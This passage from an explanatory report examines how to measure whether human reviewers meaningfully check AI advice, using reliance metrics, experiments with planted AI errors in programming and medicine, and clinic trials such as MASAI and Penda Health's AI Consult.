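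Someone who always switches has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never switches has the reverse, so a high score on one measure is uninformative without the other. The important difference is between how often the reviewer switches when the advice is right (75%) and when it is wrong (60%). Putting those shares into the signal detection formula gives a d′ of only about 0.4.

Real people may be about as bad as the hypothetical reviewer at telling good advice from bad, though they switch too rarely rather than too easily. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets and found that people adopted correct advice in only 34% of the cases where it contradicted them, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of the cases where incorrect advice contradicted it. Those averages also give a d′ of roughly 0.4.

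Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four combinations in which the person and the AI agree at the start, because agreement is not evidence of reliance. This makes sense for studying reliance, but it omits the 10 cases in which the reviewer and the AI made the same mistake. Those applicants received wrong decisions that human review did not correct. The catch rate includes these cases. The AI was wrong in 30 cases and the reviewer corrected 8, so the catch rate is 27%, well below the RSR of 40%. An organisation that records first judgments should report both measures.

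The choice of denominator matters even more for over-reliance. The reviewer accepted wrong advice in 22 of the 30 cases where the AI was wrong, or 73%. If researchers count only the cases where the reviewer started with the right answer, over-reliance is 12 out of 20, or 60%. The formula in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis divides the same 12 cases by all 60 initial disagreements, which gives 20%. Published rates of over-reliance are therefore comparable only if they use the same denominator.

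When advice is a number instead of a yes or no, researchers can use the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Suppose a doctor puts the risk of sepsis at 20%, sees a score of 60% and settles on 50%. The doctor has moved 30 of the 40 points towards the advice, so the weight is 0.75. (The review's appendix prints the fraction upside down.) The measure shows how far the advice moved the doctor, but not whether the move was an improvement. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. Since it ignores direction, a doctor who lowered the estimate to 10% after seeing the score would have a weight of 0.25, the same as one who raised it to 30%.

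### What researchers have measured so far

Raees and Papangelis searched for studies that measured appropriate reliance by what people did rather than what they said about their trust in the AI. They kept 22 of 729 search results. Ten studies used the traditional view and ten used the appropriateness view. The other two used a "dominance view", which concerns whether the technology's influence on the final decision was helpful or harmful. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), that approach expresses the influence as odds ratios instead of proportions.

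Over-reliance appeared in 13 of the studies and under-reliance in only 8. Measuring only over-reliance favours anything that makes people more suspicious of the AI, because it doesn't count the extra times they override the AI when it is right. Twenty of the studies asked for a first judgment. Few organisations collect one, so an employer or hospital usually cannot compare its figures with the published ones.

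A more serious problem is that 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or online crowd workers, and nearly half gave them tasks unrelated to their expertise. Seven used a simulated AI. A crowd worker judging hotel reviews for a small bonus has less knowledge than a nurse and much less to lose from a mistake. The formulas can be applied to nurses and hiring managers, but the typical values from these studies should not be used as targets for them.

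### How reliance and accuracy come apart

The amount of reliance on an AI is a poor guide to the quality of decisions, as *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) shows. If the AI is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases and reviewers accept 90% of its outputs, final accuracy can be anywhere from 80%, when every override falls on a correct output, to 100%, when every override falls on a wrong one. If reviewers cannot tell correct outputs from wrong ones, the expected accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, the same as Team B's result.

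A high enough override rate guarantees that a reviewer will be less accurate than the tool alone. The tool in the example made 100 errors, so anyone who overrides more than 200 outputs must reverse more than 100 correct ones. An organisation that demands frequent overrides as proof of human involvement could push its reviewers past that point.

Accuracy is just as poor a guide to participation. A hypothetical Team C overrides 50 wrong outputs and 50 correct ones. Its accuracy is 90%, the same as that of a team that approves every output unread, but its d′ is 1.6. Team C's reviewers can recognise many of the errors, and their overrides gave 50 people a right decision and another 50 a wrong one. Team B could raise its accuracy from 82% to 90% by giving up review.

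Accuracy can also rise without better participation, though less obviously, when an organisation changes the screen or adds explanations. In the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) experiment, explanations increased appropriate reliance overall, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with them (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). Higher accuracy is evidence of better participation only if the catch rate rises without a large increase in false overrides, or if false overrides fall without a drop in the catch rate.

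Luck can also make reviewers look useful. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI gets 7 of 10 cases right, a person who accepts 7 of its outputs at random will beat it about 18% of the time.

### Comparing reviewers with an ideal decision-maker

RAIR and RSR show that a reviewer made mistakes in using advice, but not how much those mistakes worsened the results or what kind of help would prevent them. To address this, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares the reviewer with a rational decision-maker who sees the same case, first judgment and advice, and chooses whichever answer has the better expected result. This decision-maker's score is the benchmark. The baseline is the score from always keeping the first judgment or always following the AI, whichever is higher. The difference between the benchmark and the baseline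 is the most that combining the person and the AI could add.

A reviewer can fall short of the benchmark in two ways. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. To separate them, Guo and colleagues calculate the score of an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real reviewer did when the two disagreed, but who can choose the cases. The licence checks give these results:

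| Who decides | Right decisions out of 200 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's first judgments alone | 150 | 75% |
| The AI alone (baseline) | 170 | 85% |
| The reviewer with advice | 168 | 84% |
| Ideal decision-maker who follows the AI in 42 of 60 disagreements | 188 | 94% |
| Ideal decision-maker with a free choice (benchmark) | 190 | 95% |

Each loss is a share of the ten points between baseline and benchmark. Reliance loss is (95 − 94) ÷ 10, or 0.1. Discrimination loss is (94 − 84) ÷ 10, or 1.0. They add up to more than 1 because the reviewer finished below the baseline. The reviewer followed the AI in 42 disagreements when the ideal number was 40, so the amount of reliance was nearly right, and a warning to trust the tool less would achieve little. The reviewer needs help recognising which outputs are wrong, perhaps by seeing the original certificate next to the AI's answer.

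Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with AI advice. The participants followed the advice too often, which the original researchers had suggested was why explanations did not help. But this accounted for little of the loss in performance, most of which came from accepting the advice on the wrong questions. In another reanalysed experiment, which used hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from the human judgments.

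Because the framework scores outcomes, an organisation can count a missed infection as worse than an unnecessary test. The benchmark is harder to set. The table's 95% assumes an ideal decision-maker who resolves every disagreement correctly, but the case files may not contain enough information to do that, so the figure is an upper bound. Guo and colleagues get a lower estimate by grouping similar cases and finding the best choice for each group. Their main conclusions held under both methods.

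The benchmark can also fail to measure participation. If the AI is better than the reviewer in every type of case, the rational policy is always to follow it, so a reviewer who approves everything unread gets a perfect score.

### Where the calculations break down

Every measure of correctness depends on the answer key, and small mistakes in the key have large effects because wrong outputs are rare. Suppose 20 of Team A's 30 "false" overrides were right, because the team noticed errors that whoever compiled the key had missed. The AI then made 120 errors and the team corrected 90 of them, so the team's catch rate rises from 70% to 75%, its false override rate falls from 3.3% to 1.1%, and its d′ rises from 2.4 to about 3. An auditor should therefore have someone re-examine the overrides marked as mistakes in the key before calculating anything.

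Many hiring decisions have no correct answer to check against, and Raees and Papangelis note that this is often true of text written by generative AI too. The switch fraction and the weight of advice still show how much the AI influenced people, but nobody can calculate a catch rate. A partial remedy is to test only the parts of the decision that have a correct answer. For example, a reviewer can be right or wrong about whether an applicant holds a licence, even if nobody can say which applicant was best.

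Decisions with more than two options cause a different problem, because a reviewer can reject a wrong output and then choose another wrong answer. If reviewers reject 70 of 100 wrong diagnoses but reach the right diagnosis in only 50, their catch rate is 50%. The other 20 rejections show that they were paying attention, so an organisation should report rejections and corrections separately. RAIR and RSR do not cover final decisions that match neither the first judgment nor the advice, and Guo and colleagues limit their framework to a choice between the two.

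Asking for a first judgment can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. A manager who has to commit to an answer must look at the file, which they might not otherwise do, and may then cling to that answer. Schoeffer and colleagues mention this risk of anchoring and add that many real decisions include no independent judgment before the AI's advice. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be rearrested. The original researchers had seen no clear difference in accuracy between people who judged first and people who saw the advice straight away, but Guo and colleagues found signs of a real effect. People who judged first relied on the AI to a more suitable degree, though they were slightly worse at choosing when to rely on it.

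RAIR and RSR therefore describe a process that includes a first judgment. If an employer makes that step permanent, the figures apply to its everyday decisions. If it asks for first judgments only during a test, it should also measure the catch rate and the false override rate on cases reviewed in the usual way, since neither rate requires a first judgment.

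## Experiments in which the AI is sometimes wrong

Researchers cannot tell from logs of ordinary decisions whether people considered the AI's advice before agreeing or simply rubber-stamped it, because both produce the same entries when the AI is right. Experimenters therefore mix wrong outputs with correct ones, without telling participants which are which, and measure how often participants catch the wrong ones. If they randomly assign participants to see the correct or wrong version of a case, the advice is the only systematic difference between the groups.

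A reviewer who accepts a planted error might have made the same mistake alone, so accepting it does not prove blind agreement. A good experiment also has people judge the same cases without advice, to show how many of the mistakes would have happened anyway. Several of the best-known experiments have no such group, which makes their results harder to interpret than they first appear.

### Programmers checking an AI's code

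The most detailed recent account of how review fails comes from programming, where researchers can establish the right answer by running the code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short tasks and an AI agent that wrote code directly into their files. In two tasks the code was correct. In two it contained a visible defect, which made an automatic check fail and came with a comment pointing to the problem. In the last two it contained a silent defect, which broke one of the task's requirements but still passed the check. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functionality.

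One task was to add up the charges on a member's account, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a cancelled charge would not reveal this error, and rerunning the supplied example might not either. But a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a nonzero balance instead of zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues measured three things that people often treat as one:

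- Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully participants think they checked the work. The researchers asked them to rate their confidence and their thoroughness from 1 to 5.
- Behavioural oversight is what participants visibly did to check, such as reading the code, returning to the requirements, running their own tests or questioning the agent.
- Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the planted defect. Over many tasks, this gives the catch rate.

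Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%) in the first round of tasks and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. Between the rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had done. One participant, who had unknowingly failed a task, said the result "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". The first-round rate is probably a better guide to reviewers who, unlike participants in the second round, have no reason to expect hidden errors.

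Participants' confidence was almost useless as a sign that they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the silent defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings, so an employer could learn little by comparing one reviewer's rating with another's. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught it.

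The researchers also traced how far each participant got with each silent defect:

| What the participant did | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory test | 33 (92%) | 32 (91%) |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 18 (50%) | 22 (63%) |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 (42%) | 20 (57%) |
| Recognised the defect | 11 (31%) | 19 (54%) |
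| Fixed the defect, by any route | 10 (28%) | 18 (51%) |

The catch rate nearly doubles in the second round, although the top row hardly changes. Participants chose better tests and understood the results better, but did not check more often. A log that recorded only whether someone had run an extra test would have looked nearly the same for both rounds. Many of the extra checks were generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code without saying what to look for. In five tasks, participants produced a result that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant.

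Time on task was a better indicator than confidence of whether participants caught the silent defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the code, so it may be a result of catching the defect as well as a cause. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they fixed the defect (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Treating pauses in typing as inattention would therefore penalise some good reviewers.

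Gaze and pulse were poor markers of whether participants caught a defect. Smart glasses recorded where participants looked. Participants as a whole made fewer eye fixations per minute when they fixed the defect, but the pattern was reversed among the 16 people who caught one defect and missed the other. The pulse signal from the glasses was too noisy to use, and heart and breathing measures from a watch did not differ reliably between caught and missed defects.

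Catch rates also depended heavily on the error. Participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in the billing task but only 8% in another. Two organisations that plant different errors therefore cannot compare their catch rates, even if their reviewers do similar work. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

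### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether training in the weaknesses of AI protects doctors from accepting its mistakes. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

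Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases. Those who received the flawed set scored 73.3%, and their first choice was right in 76.1% of cases. These averages cover all six cases, of which three contained errors. If the errors affected only those three, first-choice accuracy in them was about 29 percentage points lower. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the errors may have been larger.

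But the trial had no group without AI, so the gap between the two groups combines the harm from wrong advice in one with the benefit of right advice in the other. If good advice improves diagnosis, a doctor who noticed every error and then worked unaided would still have scored below a doctor with good advice. The researchers attribute the gap to automation bias, but they cannot tell from this design how much of it came from doctors accepting wrong answers uncritically.

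*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations that thirteen family doctors in Madrid held with simulated patients who had conditions that are difficult to diagnose. In 140 consultations, the doctor saw an AI assistant's suggestions as the conversation developed. In the other 120, the assistant produced suggestions that the doctor never saw, so the researchers could measure how often the two agreed when the assistant had no influence on the doctor. The researchers did not plant the assistant's errors. The table shows how often the doctor's first diagnosis matched the assistant's main suggestion. Its second row assumes that the suggestion was right unless the researchers classified it as wrong.

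| | Suggestion hidden | Suggestion shown |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |
| Assistant right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |

Doctors made the assistant's wrong diagnosis 57% of the time when they saw it and 40% of the time when it was hidden, so blind acceptance can't explain all of the 57%. Seeing it might explain the difference of about 17 points, which was not statistically significant. Showing the suggestion also increased agreement by about as much when the assistant was right as when it was wrong. In this small sample, then, doctors seem to have moved towards the assistant's answer without becoming more selective about when to do so.

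The assistant still helped the doctors, because it was right more often than wrong. They included the correct diagnosis among their answers in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 65% without it. Consultations with the assistant took 10.7% longer. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant, but three independent doctors judged the answers without knowing which diagnoses had been made with it.

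Radiology has the longest record of such experiments. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, the 2023 experiment mentioned earlier, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists with different levels of experience. The first ten simulated AI suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among the least experienced radiologists, accuracy was 79.7% when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the moderately experienced, it was 81.3% and 24.8%. The very experienced radiologists lost less accuracy than either group. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not test the same radiologists without AI, which is also a gap in the Pakistani trial.

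AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 study led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers examined 60 cases alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. When the tool missed a cancer, it left no mark for readers to question, and the median share of these cancers that they found fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool. When the tool marked something suspicious in a healthy woman, however, readers correctly cleared 39% of the cases, up from 21% when they worked alone. The marks carried scores, some as low as 10 out of 100, and a low score may have reassured readers about something they would otherwise have found worrying.

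The readers' eyes moved slightly less often in the cases with missed cancers, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. This drop is very small compared with the fall in cancers found. It may help researchers understand how attention shifts across many readings, but a hospital could hardly use it to tell whether a radiologist had properly examined a particular image.

Wrong AI estimates affected senior radiology residents much less than junior ones in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026). Twenty residents read written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. The estimates were appropriate for half the residents and badly wrong for the other half. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases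 with appropriate estimates and 45.3% with wrong ones. Senior residents scored 90.7% and 89.3%. They also reported very little confidence in the wrong estimates, which suggests they noticed the problem.

Dratsch's very experienced radiologists did much worse, so senior staff are not immune. Dratsch's readers had to interpret images, while the residents received the findings in words, along with wrong estimates that were 33 to 80 percentage points away from the appropriate ones. An error that contradicts the written findings so plainly is relatively easy to spot. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a subtler test, in which researchers secretly moved 30% of an AI system's mammogram ratings by a single category. Six radiologists read the same 200 examinations unaided, with the AI, and with the AI and heatmaps showing which areas had influenced it. Few experiments compare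 all three conditions, but six readers are too few to say much about radiologists in general.

Some trials measure only whether assisted work is better. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O’Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), nine general cardiologists assessed the records of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. For each patient, one cardiologist worked alone and another used AMIE, an experimental language-model system from Google. Three specialists compared the two assessments without knowing which was which. They preferred the assisted assessment in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones.

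Those are good results for patients if they hold in practice, but the trial had no planted errors, so it could not measure how often the cardiologists caught AMIE's mistakes. The cardiologists reported that AMIE had invented nothing in 91.6% of cases, but they could report only the inventions they noticed, so the number they accepted is unknown. In one case, AMIE described an abnormality of the heart muscle that was not in the imaging report, and withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it.

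### Explanations, warnings and first judgments

The most popular remedy is to have the AI explain its reasoning so that the reviewer can check it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, with 101 American radiologists and 20 real cases. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The other two formats did not improve accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

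Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors recognise the model's mistakes, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. When the top diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists adopted it in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether its justification was also wrong. Those shown step-by-step reasoning adopted a wrong diagnosis in 30% of cases, and those shown little or no explanation did so in 25% to 31%. The list therefore seems to have made errors harder to reject, but there is little sign that step-by-step reasoning helped more than a bare answer did.

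The formats also differed in how often the model was right. Over the 20 cases, it made four errors when it reasoned step by step, five when it gave a bare answer, and seven when it produced a list. The radiologists who saw its reasoning therefore had more accurate advice as well as a better explanation. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the three formats were all correct or all wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect, but this also removed the cases where the formats might have mattered most.

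Explanations can also make people more deferential. Lane and colleagues at Harvard Business School ran a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations. Some worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Those who saw rationales followed the AI more often than those who saw only recommendations, but their decisions were no better. This screening task is more like hiring than the tasks in the medical experiments are, because evaluators had to read many applications quickly and had no simple test of which deserved to succeed.

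An explanation helps a reviewer only if it is easier to check than the case itself. A reviewer can easily check a pointer to the line of a certificate that shows an expiry date. A fluent paragraph about an applicant's potential may sound convincing but gives the reviewer little to verify. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to AI output as it becomes harder to verify independently.

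Another approach is to warn reviewers about particular outputs. After his 2023 experiment, Dratsch suggested displaying the probability of each output, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*. The Pakistani researchers Qazi, Ali and colleagues later tested a similar idea in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and an accuracy rating supplied by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others.

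The researchers suggest that the warnings preserve clinical judgment, but a doctor who rejects a recommendation because its light is red may be deferring to three AI systems instead of one. In that case, the warnings would still be useful because they improved the scores, but they would not have increased the doctor's participation. A further experiment could test this by making some of the lights wrong. Doctors who were judging for themselves would catch some of those errors too.

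"Cognitive forcing" means designing a process so that people have to think before they accept the AI's advice. The software may delay the advice, show it only on request, or ask people for their own judgment first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared such designs with ordinary explanations and found that the forcing designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, but participants liked them less. An organisation that chooses a design by asking staff which they prefer could therefore end up with one that leads them to accept more wrong advice.

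First judgments also provide the data for measuring reliance. AuntMinnieEurope reports that the researchers who secretly altered mammogram ratings recommend that radiologists first read the images unaided and write down their impression. But people may stick to a first judgment even when the AI's advice is right. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions from diagnostic software improved accuracy if they came before doctors had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. If a tool is usually right, asking for a first judgment could therefore cause more errors than it prevents.

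Asking for a first judgment is therefore easiest to justify where accepting a wrong output does serious harm and the reviewer can assess the case independently. Both conditions are usually met in dismissals. For a sepsis warning that needs an answer within minutes, it may be better to ask for first judgments in only a sample of cases. In either setting, a fair trial of first judgments would report false overrides as well as the catch rate.

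These remedies may not help someone who doesn't know what to check. Many of the programmers made an effort but ran tests that could not expose the defect. Dissanayake and colleagues propose that software state what its automatic checks have covered and which requirements nobody has tested. They have not yet tried this, but it addresses the step where many of their participants went wrong.

### Whether people and AI do better together

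An organisation may also want to know whether a person and an AI system together make better decisions than either would alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. The combination also tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

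Overrides plausibly explain this pattern. People who know more than the tool can often recognise its mistakes, but people who know less cannot, and they make the result worse each time they reject a correct output. The average combines very different tasks, so it does not apply to every workplace. The experiments also date from 2020 to 2023, before most language-model assistants existed.

Most later medical experiments have not shown that doctors improve on what the AI can do alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. The trial used written cases and had 50 participants, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that doctors with GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it 74%, and the model alone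 92%. In the radiology experiment on explanations, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists. In the simulated consultations in Madrid, assisted doctors and the assistant alone did not differ significantly. The court reviewers described earlier are an exception. They outperformed their assistant on most requirements, perhaps because they could check its answers against the documents.

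Some doctors may never have obtained good advice from the model, so the gap between 76% and 92% does not prove that they rejected it. *Tool to Teammate*, a later trial of ways to organise the work between clinicians and AI, mentions poor prompting as one proposed explanation. Doctors in Goh's trial had to decide what to ask, whereas a sepsis warning or a hiring score appears without anyone asking for it. The gap is a reason to reconsider how doctors use such a model, but it does not measure how well they assessed the answers they received.

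The comparison with the better partner does not measure participation, for the same reason that final accuracy does not. It is useful for deciding whether to keep a reviewer in every case if accuracy is the only goal.

### Why the figures may not hold at work

Experimenters need enough wrong outputs to count, so they use far more than most organisations would tolerate:

| Experiment | Participants who saw AI output | Wrong outputs |
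|---|---|---|
| Python tasks | 36 programmers | 4 of 6 |
| Diagnosis with altered ChatGPT advice | 22 doctors | 3 of 6 |
| Breast-imaging risk estimates | 20 residents | Half |
| Mammograms with a commercial tool | 10 readers | 28 of 60 |
| Simulated consultations | 13 doctors | 51 of 140 shown |
| Mammograms with simulated suggestions | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 |

Diseases are also much more common in experiments than in practice. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* describes an experiment with 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, puts the figure in North American screening at about 0.4%. He also points out that people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rarer. If the same is true of wrong AI outputs, reviewers would catch a smaller share of them at work, where errors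 are rare, than in an experiment where every second or third output is wrong.

Vigilance may fade quickly after a visible failure. The programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the true drop could be much smaller. But a hiring manager or nurse may see dozens of correct outputs between errors, and none of these experiments followed reviewers through months of ordinary work with a mostly reliable tool.

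Low stakes probably have the opposite effect. A participant who misses a defect in a practice program harms nobody, and one of the programmers said, "For a high-stakes task, I would check more." A doctor at work may also order another test, ask a colleague or see the patient again the next day, and most simulations allow none of these. But a doctor at work also has interruptions and other patients waiting, so nobody can tell from a laboratory catch rate whether the rate in a particular hospital would be higher or lower.

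Planted errors can also be easier to catch than natural ones. An experimenter may put a wrong answer on a case that most doctors would get right, whereas an AI system's own errors are more likely to fall on difficult cases, where people struggle too. The doctors in Madrid, for example, made the same mistakes as the hidden assistant 40% of the time. A reviewer could therefore do well on planted errors and still miss most of the tool's own errors. An organisation can reduce this problem by planting copies of mistakes that its own tool has made.

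The medical experiments tested doctors rather than the online workers common in research on reliance, but the samples were small and some of the doctors were still in training. *Augmentation or erosion* classifies the evidence that reliance on AI harms doctors' performance as a "signal", meaning it comes from single studies or from designs open to other explanations. The experiments show that qualified people can accept wrong outputs while feeling sure of their work, but a workplace would need to test its own reviewers to learn what share of wrong outputs they catch.

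## Trials in working clinics

Trials with real patients avoid the low stakes and artificial error rates of laboratory experiments. But the researchers mainly want to know whether care improves, so they count cancers found, treatment errors or minutes spent. The clinicians' judgment may contribute a lot to those results or almost nothing, and few trials collect the data needed to tell which.

### Faster breast screening that finds more cancers

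The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial is a prominent example of AI support improving both speed and accuracy. Researchers randomly assigned women in Sweden's public screening programme to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists examine each woman's images. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also advised the radiologists as they read.

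*Augmentation or erosion* reports that in the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. A position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, reports later results in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, and their reading workload was 44% lower with AI.

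Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds in women whom screening had cleared. It tested whether AI-supported reading was no worse than standard reading on this measure. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the reduction was not statistically significant.

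The workload figure measures speed and the others measure accuracy, but none measures how carefully the radiologists read. Double reading requires 200 readings for every 100 women. If workload means the number of readings, a 44% cut leaves 112, so about 12 women in 100 had a second reader. The saving comes from the rule for assigning readers and would have been the same if the radiologists had only glanced at the images.

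The gain in detection could have come from sending the riskiest examinations to two readers, from the software's advice, or from the radiologists' own reading. Some evidence suggests that the radiologists did more than follow the scores. In the interim analysis, they recalled only 2.2% of the women in the AI group for further tests, although about 12% would have had the top score. They must have cleared most of the women with top scores, but they may have relied on the software's other advice to do it.

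A radiologist's judgment matters most when the software gives a low score to a woman with cancer, because only one radiologist reads her images. In a retrospective test of the software version that MASAI used, 87.1% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10, but only 45.0% of the interval cancers did. A trial like MASAI could therefore report what share of all cancers in women with low scores the single reader found. This needs only a breakdown of existing results by score. That share would be a minimum estimate of what radiologists catch, because some interval cancers were not yet visible at screening.

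*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's score passed a threshold, the examination went to a consensus discussion even when neither radiologist had selected it. This design made the human contribution easier to see, because researchers can separate the cancers that people found from those that only the AI flagged. But it keeps both human readings, so it doesn't save the time that MASAI saved.

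### Warnings left in red at Penda Health

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have less training than doctors. Its AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes during a visit. When a clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis, the tool returns green for no concern, yellow for optional advice or red for a serious problem. The clinician must acknowledge a red warning but can then change the decision or leave it. One clinician, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have sent a child home. Instead, she referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis.

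*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits after Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. Independent doctors rated a sample of the records without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper.

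Penda's managers closely tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last response on any part of the visit was still red. The tool also ran silently for clinicians without access, in what Penda calls shadow mode, so the researchers could calculate the same rate for them.

At first, the rate was 35–40% in both groups. Clinicians in the AI group had to acknowledge every red warning, so they complied formally from the start, but acknowledging the warnings made almost no difference to what they did. Penda then coached them, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as "champions", and showed each clinician how their rate ranked against their peers'. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other.

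Korom and colleagues point out that a high rate of warnings not acted on can mean clinicians did not see them, did not read them, or read them and decided not to act. Only the last is participation. A fall in the rate is also ambiguous, because clinicians may have learned to make better decisions or just to follow the tool.

There is good evidence that clinicians learned something. The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group but stayed at 45–50% in the other group, so clinicians in the AI group had changed their work before any warning appeared in that visit. But they may partly have learned what to write. For example, missing vital signs trigger a red response, so a clinician can avoid one by recording measurements more completely without treating the patient differently.

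There are also signs that the ranking could reward clinicians for obeying the tool. By the end of the study, at least a tenth of the clinicians with the tool left no visits in red, so they never finished a visit in open disagreement with a red warning. Yet the tool was often wrong, judging by the doctors who rated the records. They found a diagnostic error in only 46.2% of visits left in red for diagnosis. Clearing every warning did not guarantee good care either, since they found treatment errors in 33.6% of visits where the tool's last response on treatment was green.

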